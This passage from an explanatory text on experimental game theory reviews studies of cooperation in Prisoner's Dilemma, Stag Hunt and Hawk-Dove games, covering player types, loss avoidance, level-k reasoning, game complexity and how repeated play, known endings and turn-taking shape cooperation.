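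Another suggestion is that Optimists use team reasoning and do what is best for the pair. That fits their choices in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they defect although team reasoning would lead them to cooperate.

The researchers also scored each person's risk aversion as the share of their Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove choices that were hare or dove. Pessimists averaged 0.73, Optimists 0.32 and the other groups between 0.52 and 0.54. The score uses the same choices that put people in their groups, so a perfect Pessimist would score 1 and a perfect Optimist 0 by definition. The differences between groups therefore aren't independent evidence about attitudes to risk.

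"Trustful" is the most doubtful of the names. Trust gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so these players must have had some other motive as well, or have misunderstood the game. The researchers say they chose the name without an unambiguous explanation of the behaviour.

The setting may have made the Envious group larger. People had come to a festival to play games, the experiment was called "Dr. Brain", and its tutorial referred to opponents and winning points. This wording could encourage people to try to beat their partners, but the experiment had no comparison group with neutral wording to test this.

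The groups could also partly reflect the feedback people got during the session, since someone whose partner defected in an early round may have trusted the next partner less. Average behaviour changed little over time, which suggests that feedback had little effect on it, but individuals could still have reacted in different directions.

### Does each person follow one rule?

*Optimal prediction of decisions and model selection in social dilemmas using block models* (Cobo-López, Godoy-Lorite and colleagues, 2018) tested how well the groups predict choices by fitting several models to four fifths of the Barcelona data and using them to predict the rest. It left out each person's first four rounds, which were harder to predict.

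| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The four standard game types, with players grouped by k-means | 68% |
| Groups of games learned from the data, one strategy per person | 71% |
| Groups of games learned from the data, a mixture of strategies per person | 74% |

The improvement from 68% to 71% suggests that the four types are not the best way to describe how people saw the games. When the groups were not fixed in advance, the model divided the plane along lines of constant S − T. Most people cooperated where S was above T, and most defected where S was more than 5 below T. Between these two regions, some cooperated and others did not.

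The most accurate model used only three strategies, and most people mixed them. The most common was the Envious rule, which was not built into the model in advance. Another was to cooperate in about half the games, including every Harmony game but no Prisoner's Dilemma. The third was to cooperate in most games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not always in Harmony. It accounted for as many as 25% of decisions, though Cobo-López and colleagues explain that the model needed such a strategy to allow for choices that the other two ruled out. Some of the apparent mixing may therefore reflect mistakes and changes of mind.

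For comparison with these figures, someone who always guessed the more common action for the type of game, regardless of the player, would have been right about 66% of the time, judging by the cooperation rates in the full data. The comparison is rough because Cobo-López and colleagues dropped some rounds and kept the games on the borders between types. Even so, sorting people into the original groups seems to have added only a couple of percentage points. The groups summarize well how people differ, but they only modestly improve predictions of what a particular person will do next.

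### Reasoning about how others reason

In level-k theory, people differ in how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy theory, a player expects the other players to be a mixture of all the lower levels.

Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues conclude that neither theory seems to fit their results. The Undefined players resemble level 0, but no other group plays the best response to them.

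Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Barcelona experiment, calculated what cognitive hierarchy theory predicts on the same plane. In both the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove, a level-1 player cooperates only where S − T is above P − R, which was −5 in Barcelona. At that threshold, cooperation and defection have the same expected payoff against someone who chooses by coin toss, so the theory is another possible explanation of why cooperation follows S − T.

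Reasoning beyond level 1 can change players' choices in Hawk-Dove but not in the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, if level-1 players hunt stag, a level-2 player expects more than half the population to do so, which makes stag even more attractive. Players at every level above 0 therefore use the same dividing line. In Hawk-Dove, if level-1 players play dove, a level-2 player has more reason to play hawk. Just above the line, level-2 players therefore play hawk while level-1 players play dove, and just below it the choices are reversed. Each further level can divide the Hawk-Dove region into more bands. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues derived and simulated these patterns but did not fit them to the Barcelona choices.

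The reanalysis by Cobo-López and colleagues weakens the case against these theories. One of their three strategies cooperates in about half of all the games, always in Harmony and never in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a level-1 player would. The original method could easily have missed such players because it used only one average for each type of game. A level-1 player would cooperate in about half the Stag Hunts and half the Hawk-Doves, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with only about three choices in each.

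### Moving the payoffs below zero

Subtracting the same amount from every payoff does not change the best responses. Kuper-Smith and Korn used this to test whether people treat losses differently from gains. In seven experiments, with 197 people in the laboratory and 1,653 online, they shifted the payoffs of a game so that none, some or all were negative.

The study compared two ways in which losses might matter. Loss aversion means each unit lost counts for more than each unit gained. Loss avoidance means any loss, however small, carries a fixed penalty. Under loss avoidance, falling from 1 to −1 is much worse than falling from −1 to −3.

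The example tables can illustrate the difference. Here each has been shifted until only its highest payoff is positive.

| Game | Amount subtracted | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 11 | cooperate −1, defect 1 | cooperate −8, defect −6 |
| Stag Hunt | 9 | cooperate 1, defect −1 | cooperate −6, defect −4 |
| Hawk-Dove | 11 | cooperate −1, defect 1 | cooperate −4, defect −6 |

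In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, a player can now avoid a loss only by defecting, while in the Stag Hunt a player can avoid one only by cooperating. Loss avoidance should therefore reduce cooperation in the first two games and increase it in the Stag Hunt.

If only the lowest payoff is negative, the predictions change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the lowest payoff goes to a lone cooperator, so defecting always avoids a loss. In Hawk-Dove, players get it when both defect, so cooperating always avoids a loss.

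A fixed penalty makes no difference if all payoffs are positive or all are negative. It also makes no difference if two are positive and two are negative, because a player then makes a loss whenever the other defects, regardless of their own choice. These three conditions served as the comparison. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in two of the online experiments, each with 603 people.

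| Game and experiment | Only the lowest payoff negative | Comparison conditions | Only the highest payoff positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, Experiment 6 | 77 | 86 | 99 |
| Stag Hunt, Experiment 7 | 74 | 82 | 87 |
| Hawk-Dove, Experiment 7 | 91 | 76 | 49 |

The participants in Experiment 6 also played a Prisoner's Dilemma. When only the highest payoff was positive, 99% of them cooperated in the Stag Hunt and 25% cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of this gap is due to the games themselves, because defecting is dominant only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the position of zero made the gap more than three times as large as in the comparison conditions, where 86% cooperated in the Stag Hunt and 66% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

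Cooperation also changed sharply in Hawk-Dove, falling from 91% to 49% when the threat of a loss moved from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The Stag Hunt result was weaker the second time. In Experiment 7, 87% hunted stag when only the highest payoff was positive, which was not significantly different from the 82% in the comparison conditions.

Loss aversion was a much worse explanation. If losses counted double, the risk of hunting stag would double in a Stag Hunt with two positive and two negative payoffs, but the amount a player gives up by abandoning a fellow stag hunter would stay the same. Fewer people should then hunt stag than when all payoffs are positive or all are negative. Instead, more people hunted stag in both experiments, by 10 percentage points in one and 12 in the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma gave loss aversion some support, because cooperation was 14 percentage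 points lower in both experiments when all payoffs were negative than when all were positive.

These one-shot choices were hypothetical. Kuper-Smith and Korn argue that people who avoid imaginary losses would probably avoid real ones too. That is plausible, but their three paid laboratory experiments don't settle it. Loss avoidance had only a small effect on cooperation in those experiments, and none in one of them. The players met the same partner many times and mostly copied the partner's last move, which could have hidden the effect. Payment and repetition changed together, so the experiments can't separate their influence.

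### Different levels, similar gaps

People cooperated much more in these hypothetical games than in Barcelona. The table uses the comparison conditions of Experiment 7, in which each person played all three games.

| Game | Barcelona | Kuper-Smith and Korn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 29% | 63% | 34 points |
| Hawk-Dove | 40% | 76% | 36 points |
| Stag Hunt | 46% | 82% | 36 points |

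The order of the games is the same in both experiments, and the gaps between them are almost identical. This may be partly a coincidence, since the payoffs differed, but it suggests that the type of game affected choices in a similar way, while some other difference between the experiments raised or lowered cooperation in every game.

Several things could explain why the experiments found different rates of cooperation. Being generous costs no money when the choices are hypothetical. Kuper-Smith and Korn's participants made three choices without feedback, while those in Barcelona made 13 or more and saw the result of each. Kuper-Smith and Korn also excluded anyone who made a mistake in the test questions, about a fifth of the people in Experiment 7. The share of people who cooperate in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the share in another, even when the games have the same order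 of payoffs.

### Predicting choices in thousands of games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) covered a far wider range of games in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They used 1,208 computer-generated two-by-two games, most of them asymmetric, with payoffs from 1 to 50. Counting each game once from each player's side gives 2,416 decision problems. On the website Prolific, 4,673 Americans each faced 20 of these problems, making 93,460 choices in total. They had a new partner for every game and saw no results until the end, when they earned a cent per point from one randomly chosen game.

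The researchers trained a neural network to predict what share of people would choose each action from the payoffs alone. The network uses no theory of behaviour, but its accuracy indicates how much of the variation in choices is predictable. They then scored each theory on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the network's accuracy.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
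| Level-1 reasoning, with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| The same, with noise that varies from game to game | 91% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with risk aversion and noise in choices and beliefs that varies from game to game | 96% |
| A mixture of levels, with the same features | 97% |

"Noise" means that people don't always choose the action they expect to pay more, but become more likely to choose it as its advantage grows. If cooperating has an expected advantage of d, the probability of cooperating is

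1 / (1 + e^(−ηd))

where η (eta) measures how sensitive people are to the difference. If η is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the better action.

A level-1 player expects the other player to choose at random. In the example tables, this makes d −2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 in the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove, and 2 in Harmony. If η is 0.5 and the player is not risk averse, the formula gives 27% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 50% in the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove, and 73% in Harmony. With R and P fixed, d depends only on S − T, so this simple model produces the same kind of pattern as the Barcelona data.

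The success of level-1 reasoning here is compatible with the five groups. Zhu and colleagues predicted the average choices in each game and did not study differences between individuals. A mix of Optimists, Pessimists and others could produce averages that look like level-1 reasoning with noise, even if few of them reason that way.

### What makes a game complex

Letting the noise vary raised the level-1 model's score from 82% to 91%, so people must find the better action more easily in some games than in others. Zhu and colleagues searched for features of the payoffs that could explain this and combined them into an index of complexity. In the supplement to their 2024 preprint, the two features with the greatest weight are these:

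- An equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoff makes a game simpler.
- A large difference between the highest payoffs available to the two players makes it more complex.

Games were also more complex when they required more steps of reasoning, when payoffs were larger or more varied, and when the better action depended more on what the other player did. The preprint measures this dependence by taking the average gap between the two actions' payoffs and subtracting the gap between their average payoffs. The result is 0 in the example Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony tables, where the same action is always better by 2. It is 2 in the Stag Hunt and Hawk-Dove tables, where each action is better by 2 against one of the other player's two choices, so their averages are equal.

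In complex games, a given difference in expected payoff had less influence on what people chose, and people took longer to decide. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants, people also reported being less sure that they had made the best choice when the game was complex. The complexity index correlated only weakly with response time (0.23) and uncertainty (0.24), and its features explained only about a third of the variation in estimated noise.

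Whether a game has an equilibrium that is best for both players was also the most important feature for predicting the choices themselves. Harmony and the Stag Hunt have one in mutual cooperation, but Hawk-Dove and the Prisoner's Dilemma do not. This could explain why people in both Barcelona and Experiment 7 cooperated 6 points more in the Stag Hunt than in Hawk-Dove. Risk aversion alone would predict the opposite for the example tables, because the payoff from cooperating varies more than the payoff from defecting in the Stag Hunt, but less in Hawk-Dove.

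## How repeated play changes the incentives

When two players expect to meet again, the one-round table leaves out how a choice affects later rounds. A player who defects on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma table gains 2 at once. But the partner may respond by defecting, and each round of mutual defection gives each player 5 less than a round of mutual cooperation. This is why John Nash objected that Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds were really one long game. In such a game, players choose plans for the whole series, so their incentives depend on each plan's payoff over all the rounds.

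### From a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ (delta) and otherwise ends. If δ is 0.75, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) = 4 rounds on average, and nobody knows which round will be the last.

Players could follow many plans, but two are enough to show how the incentives change. The first is to defect in every round. The second, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for the rest of the game.

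Two grim trigger players each get 10 a round, or 40 on average over the whole game. Two players who always defect each get 5 a round, or 20 on average. If a grim trigger player meets a player who always defects, the defector gets 12 in the first round and the grim trigger player gets 3. Both then get 5 in each later round. There are three later rounds on average, so over the whole game the defector gets 27 on average and the grim trigger player gets 18.

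| δ = 0.75 | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim trigger** | 40, 40 | 18, 27 |
| **Row always defects** | 27, 18 | 20, 20 |

The order is now R > T > P > S, so the choice between these plans is a Stag Hunt. Risk is still 2, because a defector can exploit a grim trigger player only once. Temptation has fallen from 2 to −13, because defecting gains 2 in the first round and then loses 5 in each of three later rounds. In general,

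temptation over the whole game = (T − R) − (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ)

The table would be the same if tit-for-tat replaced grim trigger. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Like a grim trigger player, they always cooperate with a cooperator and lose only once to a constant defector.

### How likely the next round must be

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when temptation over the whole game is zero or less. Setting the formula to zero and solving for δ gives

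δ = (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/7, or about 0.29

Delaying defection doesn't change this threshold, since a player who defects after a few rounds of cooperation faces the same trade-off then as in the first round. Below the threshold, no other threat could sustain steady cooperation either, because grim trigger is the harshest punishment available.

A second, higher threshold determines when grim trigger is risk dominant. The loss from leaving mutual cooperation must then be at least as large as the loss from leaving mutual defection, which is P − S. This happens when δ reaches

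δ = (T + P − R − S)/(T − S) = 4/9, or about 0.44

This second threshold equals normalised greed plus normalised fear, or 1 − K, where K is Rapoport's index. A higher K therefore means that grim trigger becomes risk dominant at a lower probability of another round.

| δ | Average rounds | Temptation | Risk | Basin of grim trigger | Game between the two plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | none | Prisoner's Dilemma |
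| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2 | none | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | −1.33 | 2 | 0.40 | Stag Hunt, defecting risk dominant |
| 0.5 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 0.60 | Stag Hunt, grim trigger risk dominant |
| 0.75 | 4 | −13 | 2 | 0.87 | Stag Hunt, grim trigger risk dominant |

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ, so the players still need to trust each other.

### Cooperation when the end is uncertain

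*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the pair would continue. When a match ended, players started another, usually with someone else. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a match. The upper two rows and the lower two rows group the same games in different ways.

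| | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Grim trigger is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Grim trigger is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When mutual cooperation was an equilibrium but grim trigger was not risk dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. In one extreme case, δ was 0.75 and the payoffs were equivalent to T = 15, R = 10, P = 5 and S = −35. Cooperation was an equilibrium because δ exceeded the first threshold of 0.5, but by the seventh match almost nobody cooperated. People evidently took into account the very low S, which is not part of the first threshold.

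Risk dominance was not enough for high cooperation either. Grim trigger was risk dominant in three games with a δ of 0.875, but by the seventh match cooperation had reached 86% in the game with a basin of 0.95 and only 30% to 35% in the two with basins of 0.65 and 0.71. By the fifteenth match, a basin larger by 0.1 was associated with about 11 percentage points more cooperation when grim trigger was risk dominant, and had no clear effect when it was not. The students who played 16 one-round Stag Hunts on one screen responded to the basin in much the same way.

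People needed experience with the game before they responded strongly to the chance of future rounds. In a 1978 experiment, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895, and first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. Their participants played a single match at each δ, against a programmed opponent. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the newer data that, with the same payoffs, this change in δ would raise cooperation from 49% to 62% in a first match but from 20% to 81% in a fifteenth.

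What people learned depended partly on luck. They were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. They also cooperated more after a long match than after a short one, although the length of one match does not help predict the length of the next. Half of the 32 combinations came from Dal Bó and Fréchette's own papers, but the main results also held in other researchers' data.

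### The plans people follow

One of the pooled experiments used the same incentives as the example table, on a different scale, with δ at 0.75. Estimates from the choices of its 60 participants suggest that 39% played tit-for-tat, 32% played grim trigger and 14% always defected. The split between tit-for-tat and grim trigger is the least certain part, because the two look identical until someone defects. These three plans together account for most players in 15 of the 17 sets of estimates that Dal Bó and Fréchette compare, so reducing the game to two plans is a fair approximation of what people do.

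Grim trigger works less well when players can make mistakes. In a 2012 experiment, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had the computer reverse each choice with a probability of 1/8, and players saw only the resulting choices. Two grim trigger players would then have a 66% chance of seeing a defection within four rounds, which would end their cooperation for good. Many participants kept cooperating by using plans that overlooked a defection or two, or returned to cooperation after a punishment. The share of such plans rose from 47% without reversals to 74% with them.

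### When everyone knows the last round

If the players in the example table know that they will play exactly four rounds, grim trigger and constant defection earn the same totals as before (40, 27, 18 and 20). But a player facing grim trigger can now do better than with either plan by cooperating for three rounds and defecting in the fourth. This earns 42, and the other player has no later round in which to respond.

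If both players expect a defection in round four, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round three, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round. Self-interested players who follow this reasoning, called backward induction, defect in every round. The reasoning doesn't work when the game ends at random, because the players have no known last round to start from.

In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) tested this with New York University students, who played 20 or 30 matches of either four or eight rounds. In both games, R was 51 and P was 39. T was 87 and S was 5 in the harder game, while T was 63 and S was 22 in the easier one. The last two columns show how cooperation changed from matches 1–15 to matches 16–30.

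| Game | Basin of grim trigger against constant defection | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, 4 rounds | 0 | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Harder, 8 rounds | 0.59 | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easier, 4 rounds | 0.59 | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easier, 8 rounds | 0.81 | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

Extra rounds seem to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. In the two middle rows, one game was twice as long as the other, but the basin was the same, and first-round cooperation was the same within the margin of error. This is evidence against the explanation many researchers had assumed, that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds.

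As players gained experience, they cooperated more in the first round of the eight-round games and less in the last round of every game. Embrey and colleagues explain this by players learning to cooperate with a cooperator up to some chosen round and then defect. In the easier eight-round game, 57% of play fitted such a plan in the first match and 89% in the last. Early defections became rarer as players stopped experimenting.

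But the best response to someone who will defect from round seven is to defect from round six. Among pairs who got through the first round of that game without a defection, the most common round for the first defection became earlier by about one round every ten matches. Previous studies that looked only at the average round of first defection could therefore find that average moving in either direction.

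Embrey and colleagues also simulated 1,000 matches with a learning model fitted to each student. In the easier eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still falling very slowly and could remain above 80% even after much experience. In the other three games, it soon dropped below 10%. These figures depend on people continuing to learn as they did in the laboratory.

When players know which round is the last, they face the same temptation to defect in it as in a one-round game. This may help explain why Mengel found temptation the best predictor of cooperation in games of fixed length. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games with known and random endings but the same average length, and people cooperated more when the ending was random. Players seem to understand the difference. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people what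 they expected their partner to do, and people's answers were generally accurate and changed differently over time in the two kinds of game.

Fast reactions can sustain cooperation even when players know when the game will end. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players switch actions at any moment during a 60-second game while their payoffs accumulated. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases. It was less than half that when the minute was divided into eight rounds, and close to zero in one-shot play. If the example payoffs were for a full minute and a partner took one second to respond, defecting would gain only 2/60, about 0.03, before the partner defected too.

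### Taking turns

Players in a repeated Hawk-Dove game can also take turns defecting. Each then averages (T + S)/2 per round, which is more than steady cooperation gives if T + S is greater than 2R. In the example table, taking turns averages slightly less than cooperating, 9.5 instead of 10. If T rises from 12 to 14, the average from taking turns rises to 10.5. In the snowdrift story, taking turns and steady cooperation give the same average.

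Taking turns has another advantage in Hawk-Dove. It needs no threat, because each turn is already an equilibrium of the one-round game. The arrangement can therefore hold at any δ, even in a known last round.

Steady cooperation needs a threat of punishment, because either player could gain 2 by defecting. If anyone who defects must yield in every later round while the other player defects, a defector gets 12 once and 7 in each later round, instead of 10 every round. Cooperation therefore holds if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − S), or 2/5.

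Turn-taking can also be the better solution in a Prisoner's Dilemma where T + S is above 2R, but there it does need a threat. If T is 20 in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, for instance, the player who yields gives up 2 and does so only to get the next turn. If a refusal to yield leads to permanent mutual defection, turn-taking holds when δ is at least (P − S)/(T − P), or 2/15. Steady cooperation would need a δ of at least 2/3 and give a lower average payoff per round.

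The players still have to settle who defects first. In the Hawk-Dove table with δ at 0.75, the player who defects first expects 39.4 over the whole game, while the other expects 36.6. *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2011) models players who can't talk and who choose at random until one defects and the other cooperates, after which they alternate. In the model, players take longer to start alternating when the gap between T and S is wider if defecting is dominant, but not always in Hawk-Dove.

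Even young children find this solution. In Grueneisen and Tomasello's *Children Coordinate in a Recurrent Social Dilemma by Taking Turns*, 40 five-year-olds played a repeated game of Chicken in pairs. Each child steered a toy train carrying a reward towards the other's. If neither swerved, the trains crashed and both children got nothing. The pairs often decided to take turns swerving so that each child could earn the big reward, as Science News' *Children negotiate taking turns surprisingly early in life* (2014) reports. Differences in dominance also helped to determine who yielded.

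Adults take turns in related games, such as one in which two people choose between a good and a bad fishing spot and must share if they pick the same one. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) found that players who had succeeded by taking turns taught the practice to new partners. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, observed turn-taking even when players knew which round was last and had a dominant action that should have ruled it out. In these games, however, players do poorly if both yield, so they have less reason to consider steady cooperation than they would in Hawk-Dove.

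### Partners and strangers

Playing many rounds is not enough to create these incentives if partners keep changing. A player who defects in one round faces someone else in the next, who usually doesn't know about the defection and has no reason to punish it. Players can still learn from strangers how people tend to behave, as students did when Oprea and colleagues matched them with whole groups in Hawk-Dove, but a self-interested player has little reason to return a favour.

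In theory, a small group could enforce cooperation without anyone knowing who defected. If everyone who meets a defector then defects on their next partners, defection spreads through the group until it reaches the person who started it. In 2009, John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested this in groups of 6 and 14, with δ at 0.9 and payoffs that allowed this kind of cooperative equilibrium. Cooperation in the groups soon resembled that in one-shot games, but it rose slightly with experience in fixed pairs playing the same game.

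Knowing how others have behaved can partly make up for not having a fixed partner. Also in 2009, Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari showed people in groups of four what each member had done. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in the second round.

| | Partner had defected in round 1 | Partner had cooperated in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner as in round 1 | 40% | 96% |
| New partner | 62% | 89% |

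People treated new partners according to how those partners had treated others, so players benefited from having a good record. They responded about twice as strongly to how a partner had treated them as to how that partner had treated others.
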